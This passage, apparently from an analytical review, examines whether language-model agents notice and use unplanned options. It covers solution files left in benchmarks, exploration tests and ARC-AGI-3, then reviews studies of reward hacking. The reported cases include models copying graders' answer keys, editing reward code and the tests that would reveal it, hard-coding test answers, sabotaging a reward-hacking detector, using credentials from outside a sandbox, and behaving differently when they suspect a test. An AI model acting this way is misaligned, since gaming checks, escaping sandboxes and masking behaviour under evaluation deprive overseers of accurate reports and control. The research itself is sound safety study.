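The researchers adapted three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, such as system administration and data processing. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents fix reported problems in real software. In AppWorld, they do everyday tasks, such as managing emails and calendars, by sending commands to simulated apps. For the first two, the researchers put the solution in the agent's working directory as solution.sh. For AppWorld, they added a "solution" command to the list that agents see when they ask for help. The command was described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

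Agents normally attempted each task ten times. If an agent discovered the solution in c of its n attempts, the chance that a random selection of k attempts includes at least one discovery is

discovery@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The researchers average this over all tasks. With four discoveries in ten attempts, for example, discovery@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 67%, and discovery@1 is simply 40%. They calculate interaction@k in the same way from the attempts in which a command referred to the solution, and pass@k from those in which the agent completed the task.

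The table shows results for single attempts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 are general models with downloadable weights. The third model is a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The last column is the rate of use divided by the rate of discovery.

| Benchmark | Model | Discovered | Used | Used if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
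| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
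| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b therefore has about a 37% chance of using the solution (0.81 × 0.46). Perfect discovery would raise this only to 46%, while using every solution it discovered would raise it to 81%. On AppWorld, the same model saw the command's description in 97.54% of runs and called the command in 0.53%. These percentages would fit 570 runs (57 tasks with ten attempts each), with the command called in 3 of them.

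Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs, even with the best settings. That is true of most rows in the table, but GLM-4.7 and the fine-tuned Command A used about 63% of the solutions they discovered on Terminal-Bench.

Using a solution also didn't guarantee success. Without solutions, gpt-oss-120b completed 44.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts. With solutions available, its success rate rose by 11.4 percentage points. It should have risen by about 21 points (0.37 × 0.555) if every run that used a solution had succeeded and the agent had used solutions equally often on easy and hard tasks. The agent may have sometimes read the file without following it, or used it mainly on tasks it could already do. The gains on AppWorld and SWE-Bench were 2.6 points and 1.0 point.

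### Between seeing the solution and using it

Another language model classified the unused solutions, which gives a rough idea of whether agents failed to notice a solution, judged it not worth looking at, or never got round to opening it.

When gpt-oss-120b discovered a Terminal-Bench solution but didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the solution in 50.0% of cases. In another 44.6%, it mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it. It preferred its own approach in 4.9% of cases, and in 0.6% it planned to look but never did. If any mention counts as noticing, and every agent that used the solution had noticed it, the chance of use breaks down as

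0.81 × 0.73 × 0.63 × 0.99 ≈ 0.37

The factors are the chances that the agent discovers the solution, notices it, decides to look at it, and follows through. By this estimate, agents mostly fail to notice the solution or decide not to look at it, and they hardly ever fail to follow through. The 0.73 is probably too high, because a mention doesn't always mean that the agent noticed the solution, as the phone-message example showed. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 didn't mention 75.7% of the solutions it left unused. On SWE-Bench, both models failed to mention more than 96% of theirs.

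### Reasoning, tools and training

More reasoning considerably increased use of the solution on two of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its low reasoning setting, 28% at medium and 37% at high. Part of the increase came from discovering more solutions, but the share of discovered solutions that it used also rose, from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, overall use rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. On AppWorld, use stayed at or near zero at every setting.

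How often the agent used the solution also depended on its instructions. The 37% was measured with the standard Terminal-Bench instructions in these experiments, which included a direct order that the agent "must investigate every file you discovered". With the basic instructions, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs. General advice to explore raised this to 29%, and adding advice to be curious raised it to 30%. The order to investigate every file also gave the best success rate when there was no solution to find.

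An extra tool had the opposite effect. On SWE-Bench, the researchers compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a file-editing tool, running both in two surrounding programs, Terminus and SWE-agent. Adding the editor reduced gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus and from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent. For a version of Command A fine-tuned on software tasks, use fell from 21.5% to 19.0% in Terminus and from 11.1% to 5.4% in SWE-agent. The paper's claim that a bare command line "roughly doubles" use therefore fits SWE-agent better than Terminus.

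Giving an agent one useful option can make it less likely to use another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing right away, whereas agents without one have to examine more files first. The editor also improved success on the tasks, so agents that had it may have had less need for a ready-made solution.

To measure the effect of narrow fine-tuning, the researchers compared two versions of Command A, one fine-tuned on a broad range of terminal tasks and the other on roughly the same amount of AppWorld data. On AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained model completed more tasks in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained model completed slightly more tasks (69% against about 66%) and used the solution at least once on far more tasks (41.5% against 26.9%). On Terminal-Bench,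 the broadly trained model used the solution in 50.3% of runs, compared with 40.8% for the AppWorld-trained model.

The base model could hardly do these tasks, so this does not show that fine-tuning makes a model less curious. Specialisation also does not always reduce use of the solution. On SWE-Bench, the version fine-tuned on software tasks used the solution more often (21.5%) than the one fine-tuned on terminal tasks (14.8%).

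The researchers' choice of training examples may have contributed. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept only the shortest successful attempt, which would tend to remove detours to look at unfamiliar files. They also suspect a more general cause: in expert demonstrations, a command's output nearly always fits the expert's plan, so a model learns to look for what it expects. Three attempts to train the models out of this habit failed. In one, the researchers removed files partway through a task and later put them back.

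### Did the agents refuse on purpose?

An agent might recognise a solution but not use it because it suspects a trap or because opening the file seems like cheating. The classification found no cases of suspicion for gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 on any benchmark. It had no separate category for concerns about cheating, but an agent that said it ought to do the work itself would probably have been counted under "prefers its own approach", which accounted for at most 4.9% of unused solutions.

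Changing the file's name made almost no difference on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.1% of runs when the file was called solution.sh and 37.5% when it was called README.md. This counts against scruples as the explanation, because a scrupulous agent should have fewer qualms about opening a README. On SWE-Bench, including an instruction to read the file first in its name brought no improvement either.

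The researchers also tested whether agents could use the solution when prompted. When gpt-oss-120b discovered it, they sent a message asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use rose from 37% to 53%. When the task instructions told the agent to find the file and run it, use rose to 95%, which rules out the possibility that the agent was generally unable to use such files. But the instruction also gave the agent permission to run the file, so the increase from 53% to 95% could come from removing a scruple about using it as well as from pointing out the option.

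Together, the checks make conscious refusal an unlikely explanation for most of the Terminal-Bench results. A model could still have learned in training to avoid answer keys, and do so without writing about it. The sorting model received only the agent's written reasoning and actions from the three turns after each discovery, which might not reveal such a habit. This possibility is most plausible for AppWorld, where the description made clear that the command would give away the answer and more reasoning barely changed the result.

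### Newer models

None of these models was among the strongest of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the models that were. The experiments include one comparison between generations. GLM-4.7 used the solution more often than its predecessor, GLM-4.5, on Terminal-Bench (49.9% of runs versus 35.2%) but less often on AppWorld (0.3% versus 2.5%).

Other research suggests that newer agents often use resources they find in their environment, although the rates vary widely. In *SEAR* (2026), language models wrote programs to control simulated robots, and files in the environment described the exact shapes of the objects. Nobody told the models to read these files. Anthropic's Opus read them in 54% to 88% of runs, depending on the benchmark, while Kimi K3 read them in 23% of the runs counted for it. The programs could also call a function that reported whether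 the task was complete. On one benchmark, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's graded programs called it, compared with only 5% of Opus's. Coding agents ordinarily read data files, so these rates can't be fairly compared with rates of using an answer key.

Some agents look for answer keys. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) reports that coding agents read a reference solution in a neighbouring folder in 77 runs. When the researchers repeated the most important tests with the real files out of reach and decoys in their place, some agents still went looking. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026), each agent's workspace contained a shared folder that the agents had not been told about. They could find it because their instructions told them to explore, and they used it to communicate.

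An agent can also notice an option and not use it. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes agents that had access to public-service records but no specific task. They read the records in 97% of runs but produced something or chose a task for themselves in only 19%. Nine of the ten models named something they could act on in 72% of runs and worked on it in 4.3%. Pointing the agents to the files without setting a task made little difference. Giving them an explicit task made them produce more and read less. The models included small, older ones such as GPT-4.1-mini, and in many runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, so some of this inaction may have been deference.

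### Options without labels

An agent can infer what solution.sh is for from its name. In an environment with less informative names, the agent has to try things to find out what they do. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on simple bandit problems in 2024 and found that most explored poorly, but those models are now several generations old.

In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) tested models in two text environments. The updated paper includes models released in 2025. In the first environment, Feature World, a hidden rule determines which objects give a reward, and the agent tests objects to find one. Suppose there are five colours and five shapes, and the rule rewards one colour or one shape. A red cube tests "red" and "cube" at the same time, so an agent that never repeats a colour or shape needs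 at most five tests. An agent that picks at random would find a rewarding object within five tests only 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5).

Claude 3.7 and both versions of Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched the best possible strategy when the rule involved a single feature. Most models did much worse when the rule required a combination of features, such as red and square, especially when there were many colours, but Gemini 2.5 Pro remained close to the best possible result.

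The second environment, Alchemy, requires the agent to remember what it has learned. The agent dips stones in potions to make them more valuable, then puts them in a cauldron to score. The potions' effects depend on a hidden "chemistry" that stays the same for ten trials and then changes. Sawyer and colleagues compared the models with a simple strategy of dipping random stones in random potions without keeping track of the results. Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat this strategy without any special help, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did not.

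No model improved significantly from the first trial to the later ones without help. Gemini didn't because it had already learned enough during the first trial to do well. When the researchers had the models summarise their observations after each trial, all but o4-mini improved over the ten trials. When the chemistry changed without warning, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered with summaries and some background information about the game, but their scores collapsed without them. Each result comes from only ten episodes.

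Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, looked at individual moves. Their agents walk around a grid to find and complete tasks, some of which depend on others. The tasks have meaningless names such as "YK2A", so an agent can't guess which one comes next. If no known task is ready to complete, the agent has to explore, and a step that takes it no closer to any unvisited square counts as an exploration error. Failing to head for a task that is ready can count as an exploitation error. Some repeated loops also count as errors.

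The best of the 13 models succeeded every time. Across all 13, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 95% of the variation in success, while exploitation errors accounted for less than 1%. This gap is partly due to the design, since an agent can't complete a task it never finds. Simple changes could reduce the errors. An instruction to prioritise exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, and an organised record of the map and tasks raised it to 93%.

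In other experiments, agents settled too soon on options they had already found. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that simple programs consistently outperformed language models on several search tasks. In one of these, a small model often found a local peak early and made most of its remaining moves nearby. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), Karim and Keon gave five models a limited number of noisy laboratory measurements. Three of the models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates. When the researchers gave the models a list of untried candidates, they re-tested less, and on real protein data two of them made much better final choices.

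### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple visual games with no instructions. An agent has to work out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), which describes the preview version, notes that each new level introduces new mechanics, so agents repeatedly face mechanics they have not seen before. The full benchmark appeared in March 2026. Its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives poor exploration and a failure to revise hypotheses as reasons AI systems do worse than people.

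That gap closed within months. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

These scores depend heavily on the program around the model, since an agent gains little from running experiments if it loses track of the results. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% in this second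 set-up even with its reasoning setting at "none". Constantin also warns against the popular comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its context condensed.

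Smaller models have also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open model, that scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard. The agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions, then writes the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files it can consult later. Its weights were not trained on the test games. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the official ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

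These results bear on the argument in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) that current language-model agents vary their actions but don't improve a model of their environment. The paper defines a curious agent as one that predicts how the environment will respond, corrects its predictions from what it observes, chooses actions for what they will teach it, and keeps what it learned after the original observations have left its context. It allows the model of the environment to consist of written hypotheses outside the network. Frieder's agent seems to meet most or all of these conditions with frozen weights. It is less clear whether GPT-6 Astra does, because much of its process is hidden, but ARC Prize reports that it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan.

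So the strongest agents can work out what an unlabelled option does, but this doesn't show that they would investigate one during an ordinary task. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent can't make progress until it learns what its actions do. In Terminal-Bench, it already has a task and a familiar way of working on it, so it can ignore a strange file and carry on.

### How much does the label contribute?

A direct way to test whether names matter is to change them and leave everything else alone. Park and colleagues came close when they compared meaningless names with the steps of cooking pasta. With the pasta names, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of runs with either set of names. With the pasta names, it made fewer exploitation errors but more exploration errors, perhaps because it pursued the familiar steps and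 neglected the rest of the map. The experiment covered only two models and one kind of recipe, so it shows that names can matter a great deal but not how much they usually matter.

Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found a similar advantage for meaningful options. In their tests, language models were worse than a simple linear regression at using past results to choose the best action. But they helped when there were many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good ones to try. An agent at a command line is in this situation, with far too many possible commands to test one by one.

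Labels therefore probably account for much of the advantage that weaker models have in unfamiliar software. The best models of late 2026 can do without labels in ARC-AGI-3, although they still bring general knowledge about objects and games. A label is also not enough by itself, because gpt-oss-120b read an accurate description of the AppWorld command in nearly every run but almost never called the command.

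### Different worlds

Language models and policies trained by reinforcement learning have mostly faced different tests, so their rates are hard to compare. In the double E-maze, two of three agents kept to the long route. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b left the solution unused in 63% of runs. The proportions are similar, but the first is a share of types of trained agent and the second is a share of a single model's runs.

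The benefit of the new option also differs between the maze and Terminal-Bench. Every long trip in the maze used up time, so an agent that took the shortcut could make more trips to the goal and score more points. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that can already complete a task gets the same score whether or not it opens the solution, so passing over the solution may not have lowered the score in some of the 63%. The simplified Atari games can't inform this comparison because the study that introduced them compared reinforcement-learning agents with people, not with language models.

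Alchemy comes closest to a test shared by both kinds of agent. Sawyer and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning agents in the original Alchemy study failed to beat the simple random rule after a billion episodes of training, whereas Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini beat it with no training on the task. But the language models played a text version in which words like "potion" and "cauldron" suggest what to do, and the reinforcement-learning agents dated from 2021. Alchemy also tests how well an agent learns new rules when it has to experiment to score well, rather than whether an agent that already has a reliable method will try a newly available option.

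## Was the option really absent from the language model's training?

All these comparisons assume that the option was new to the agent. Researchers can ensure this for a maze agent because the program keeps the door locked, the training run has a definite start and end, and the agent learns from nothing else. Anyone in doubt can search the log for a step that took the agent through the doorway.

A language model learns first from a large part of the internet and then from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an agent. Developers rarely publish the details of either stage, and even they may find it hard to say what a model has encountered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for security tests in which the company's models had reached the internet by mistake. The first search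 covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some of them from reinforcement-learning environments, and an automated pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review.

Internet access leaves traces such as web addresses, but a loophole may leave nothing to search for, especially if nobody knows yet that it exists. If post-training includes 10 million episodes and the model earns reward through some loophole in one episode out of 10,000, it gets 1,000 rewarded examples, perhaps enough to teach a habit. Somebody who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would still have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of seeing none of those examples.

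### Four levels of novelty

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. The honest method takes about eight commands. o3 listed the contents of the task folder, noticed the grading program's file of precomputed answers, and copied the answers in two commands. Saying that o3 had never seen this option could mean several things.

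| Level | What the model met in training | In o3's case |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | Never this exact option, though perhaps others like it | Never this particular answer file |
| New type | Nothing of the kind | No mention of answers stored beside a task |
| Described type | Text about such options, but no reward for using one | Forum posts about leaked answer files |
| Rewarded type | Reward for using such options, during post-training | Training tasks where copying from such a file paid off |

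A new instance is easy to arrange but proves little, because it is compatible with any of the other three levels. The benchmark's software generated o3's answer file, so the instance was almost certainly new. The type was surely not new, given how much people have written about leaked answers and badly protected tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether training had rewarded o3 for using either. The same uncertainty applies to the BrowseComp case, where Claude Opus 4.6 identified its test and decrypted the answers.

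The levels also depend on how broadly we define the type. o3 read the grader's private data, but it also checked for an index before searching a huge file, which is good practice that ordinary training probably rewards all the time. Thaman quotes one written rationale in which an agent says it looked in the folder for efficiency. A model could therefore pick up a habit that leads it to loopholes without ever being rewarded for using one.

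### Two hypotheses

Two hypotheses, which lead to different predictions, could explain why a language-model agent takes a loophole that its designers did not plan for. The reasoning hypothesis is that the agent reads what is there during use, infers what the option does and sees that it would help. The habit hypothesis is that post-training has rewarded the model for exploiting other loopholes, and it carries over a general tendency to look for and take them.

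| Test | Reasoning hypothesis | Habit hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| An unfamiliar type of loophole | The agent uses it if it can tell what the option does and that it helps | Use rises with training on other loopholes and falls as the new type resembles them less |
| A model never rewarded for a loophole | A capable model still uses some | The model uses few or none |
| A change in context alone | Use follows what the context implies about the option's results and whether it is allowed | Use changes little, unless the context resembles situations where loopholes paid off |

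The last row separates the hypotheses least well, because a habit can depend on circumstances. Drivers who speed only on empty roads still have a habit of speeding. If cheating changes sharply with context, that rules out a habit of cheating everywhere, but not a habit triggered by certain cues.

### Training on one loophole, testing on another

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of carry-over in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the last environment, which was not used in training, the model could edit the code that calculated its reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes such conditions as making hacking "possible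 but not prompted".

The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so training on the milder loopholes clearly made a difference. The result supports two predictions of the habit hypothesis, one for an unfamiliar type and one for a model without the training. The effect is very small, however, since the trained model left its reward alone in 99.86% of trials. And although the training tasks had not included editing one's own reward, the model's training text may well have described it, since AI researchers had discussed the possibility for years.

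Later work found much more carry-over between more similar loopholes. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three small Qwen models trained on tasks where they could override the program that checked their answers. The researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. There, the models could exploit the visible tests by writing code that returned the expected answers without solving the problem. These exploits became more common in all three models after fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Between 5% and 40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits.

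The paper concludes that the models had learned a disposition to exploit proxy rewards, because overriding a checker and hard-coding answers are different techniques. That seems plausible, and comparing the same models before and after training is a strength of the study. But both techniques make a program appear to pass its tests, so the models may have learned something narrower, such as that passing the visible check is what counts in programming tasks.

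The distance is greater in a study of legal loopholes, which gives some support to each side. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training models to exploit regulations and closing off each exploit once the model had found it. The measure was recall, roughly the share of the known loopholes that a method found. Models trained directly on synthetic and on fictional regulations reached about 52% on each. Training on historical regulations instead did better on both, by more than 15 points for the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). Picking the best of several checkpoints inflates this result, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

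So practice with real regulations carried over to fictional ones. But in the same paper, sampling many answers from a model and keeping the best found 60.6% of the loopholes in the fictional regulations without further training. This was more than direct training on those regulations found, as the reasoning hypothesis would predict, at least for a model whose earlier post-training had not already included similar practice. Practice at finding loopholes may also make a model better at spotting new ones without making it more inclined to use them when nobody has asked it to.

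### Loopholes in real training environments

Researchers built the environments in these experiments to be exploitable. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) chose programming environments that Anthropic had used to train its models and that they knew were vulnerable. They first gave a pretrained model information about some of the possible hacks, through extra documents or in its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. In the terms used above, this turned a described type into a rewarded one.

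The model learned to hack, and its behaviour also got worse in tests unrelated to passing programming checks. Thaman's summary of the results includes deception-like behaviour during alignment tests and acts resembling sabotage. When MacDiarmid and colleagues asked the model to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to undermine the work in 12% of runs.

This is strong evidence that rewarded loopholes can change a model's general tendencies, but the habit hypothesis doesn't fully explain it, because sabotaging a detector did not raise any score in the test. Training seems to have changed how the model behaves when it has a chance to act against its developers, more than it created a habit of taking loopholes. Another experiment in the same work fits this reading. The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting.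 The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour in the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The same acts were rewarded, but their effect on the model's other behaviour depended on what the instructions had said about them.

Saying the same thing in documents beforehand seems to work less well. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One resembled a magazine feature about a famous game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles to collect points. They then trained the model on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, which it could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the answers. A single pass through the problems took only 24 updates. As a control, they used a version of the environment with these loopholes closed. The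 documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that followed from rewarded hacking.

The comparison matters for the four levels because it suggests that reading about a loophole, even in text that describes it favourably, has a different effect from being rewarded for using it. So a model that "already knew about" an exploit may still not have a habit of using it.

### Related models with different post-training

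Neither of these experiments measures how often a model that has never been rewarded for using a loophole exploits one in realistic work. Thaman comes closest, with tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs that can be solved either honestly or by a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

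The gap is far too large to be chance, with confidence intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%. (The paper's rates for individual groups of tasks are less reliable. Some are as low as 0.4%, but a single exploit among the 60 scored steps it describes for each group would be 1.7%.) The meaning of the gap is less clear. R1-Zero's training may have rewarded loopholes. It may also have taught the model to reason at length and keep trying things, in which case the reasoning hypothesis would also predict that it finds more loopholes. Thaman calls the comparison observational because all of the post-training differs between the models.

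General ability does not explain the differences between models very well. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed similar shares of the tasks (86.7% and 88.5%), but o1 exploited shortcuts in 6.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Reinforcement learning alone is probably not the explanation either, because Thaman says the Claude 4.5 models also had it, as part of a broader programme of training for safety and helpfulness.

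The same models all took shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks, in which the shortcuts were unchanged but the honest solution needed a median of 23 commands instead of 12. The rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% for V3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 went from none to 1.2%, although an increase that small could be chance for any one model.

Thaman suggests that exploits become attractive when they are much simpler than honest work, which would be a kind of judgement made during use. But longer runs also give an agent more chances to stumble on a shortcut. If every command carried the same small chance of an exploit, going from 12 commands to 23 would raise R1-Zero's rate to about 25%, slightly above what Thaman observed. The same calculation raises V3's rate to only about 1.2%, well short of the observed 3.9%. Task length could therefore explain the whole increase for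 R1-Zero, the model that exploited most, but V3's increase seems to require some further response to difficulty.

### The same weights in a different context

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) kept the weights fixed and varied what agents could read. The tasks were programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

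Most of the 17 experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' previous submissions. Each submission was labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accepted cheat does two things at once. It shows the agent a method that works, and it suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid's other experiments help to separate these:

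- Permission without a method. A sentence explaining that submissions are accepted when they pass the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.
- A method without permission. An AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated themselves.
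- Permission withdrawn. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut cheating from 96% to 68%.
- A hint about what the designers wanted. A note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating by another model, gpt-4.1, from 86% to 44%.

Both permission and method evidently matter. The agents' responses to the audit and the note suggest that many used what the context implied about the cheat, as the reasoning hypothesis predicts. But a large share kept cheating anyway. Vaid also found that agents wrote their own code instead of pasting in a teammate's.

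The evidence is weaker on whether agents can work out a new option, because hard-coding an expected answer was hardly new. It is among the best-known ways of cheating on a programming test, and the experiments with Qwen models show how easily training can reward it. For gpt-5.6-luna, it was at least a type of option described in the training data. A model trained to cheat when cheating seems acceptable would have produced much the same results.

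Because the weights were frozen, the effect of seeing an accepted cheat could persist only through text, and most of it disappeared with the conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

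Training still determined how much the context affected each model. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. The odds of cheating (the ratio of cheating to not cheating) rose about 62-fold for gpt-4.1 and 7-fold for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which shows that it had noticed the problem and makes inability an unlikely explanation.

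This is not enough evidence to rank developers. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues (2026), who found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Differences between related models may be as large as differences between companies.

### Two versions of Mythos

In November 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs). Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec's (2026) release report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

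The usual contrast between maze policies and language-model agents doesn't explain this gap, because both versions are language-model agents. That makes it possible for them to find and use something outside their sandbox, but it doesn't determine whether they do so in 3% of cases or 39%. The network's design may have changed between the two versions, although Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the newer one as an upgrade of the same line. A change in training is the more natural explanation. Post-training can evidently reduce the use of an option as well as increase it, which a narrowly fine-tuned model's lower use of visible solutions also suggested.

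Mythos 5.2 can probably still notice such options. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test. Pogorelec also quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results when searching for flaws in Firefox. A model that finds obscure bugs at this rate should be able to find a stray password.

The newer model may, however, have been better at recognising a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. It judged that in 43% of them the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction. The audit and the sandbox scenarios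 are different tests, so their percentages cannot be subtracted from each other. But part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could be due to the newer model behaving better when it suspects a test. That would also be in-context adaptation, and it would make the model look more changed than it is.

### How both hypotheses can hold

Reasoning and habit can affect different steps of the same decision. An agent can notice an option and work out what it does mostly by reading and reasoning during use. Whether it looks for options in the first place, and whether it considers a forbidden or unintended method worthwhile, may depend more on what training has rewarded. A low probability at any of these steps can make the agent unlikely to use the option. In Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5 had worked out exactly what was wrong with the test and still did not cheat.

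The best support for the reasoning hypothesis comes from Vaid's changes to the record, V3's greater use of shortcuts on harder tasks, and the loopholes that models found in fictional regulations without further training. The before-and-after comparisons by Denison, MacDiarmid and their colleagues, and those in the Qwen experiments, support the habit hypothesis. They show that rewarding loopholes is enough to make models take more of them, but not that a model needs such rewards to take one. Either hypothesis could explain the gap between V3 and R1-Zero.

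None of these experiments cleanly tests the level of novelty that would matter most, a type of option the model had never read about. Checkers, test files and passwords are all common in the text that language models learn from. When one of these agents takes an option nobody planned for, it is usually safest to describe the option as a new instance of a type the model has probably read about, and to leave open whether training rewarded such options unless the developer can answer that.

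## Which kind of agent fits the edge instantiation argument?

The edge instantiation argument best fits an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and ranks its plans by a single score. A fixed policy usually can't find the extreme option. A language-model agent can sometimes find it, but it also weighs instructions and norms, and it often stops at the first plan that works.

Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that the highest-scoring option tends to be an extreme one that the designers would reject. For this to cause trouble with a particular agent, four things have to be true:

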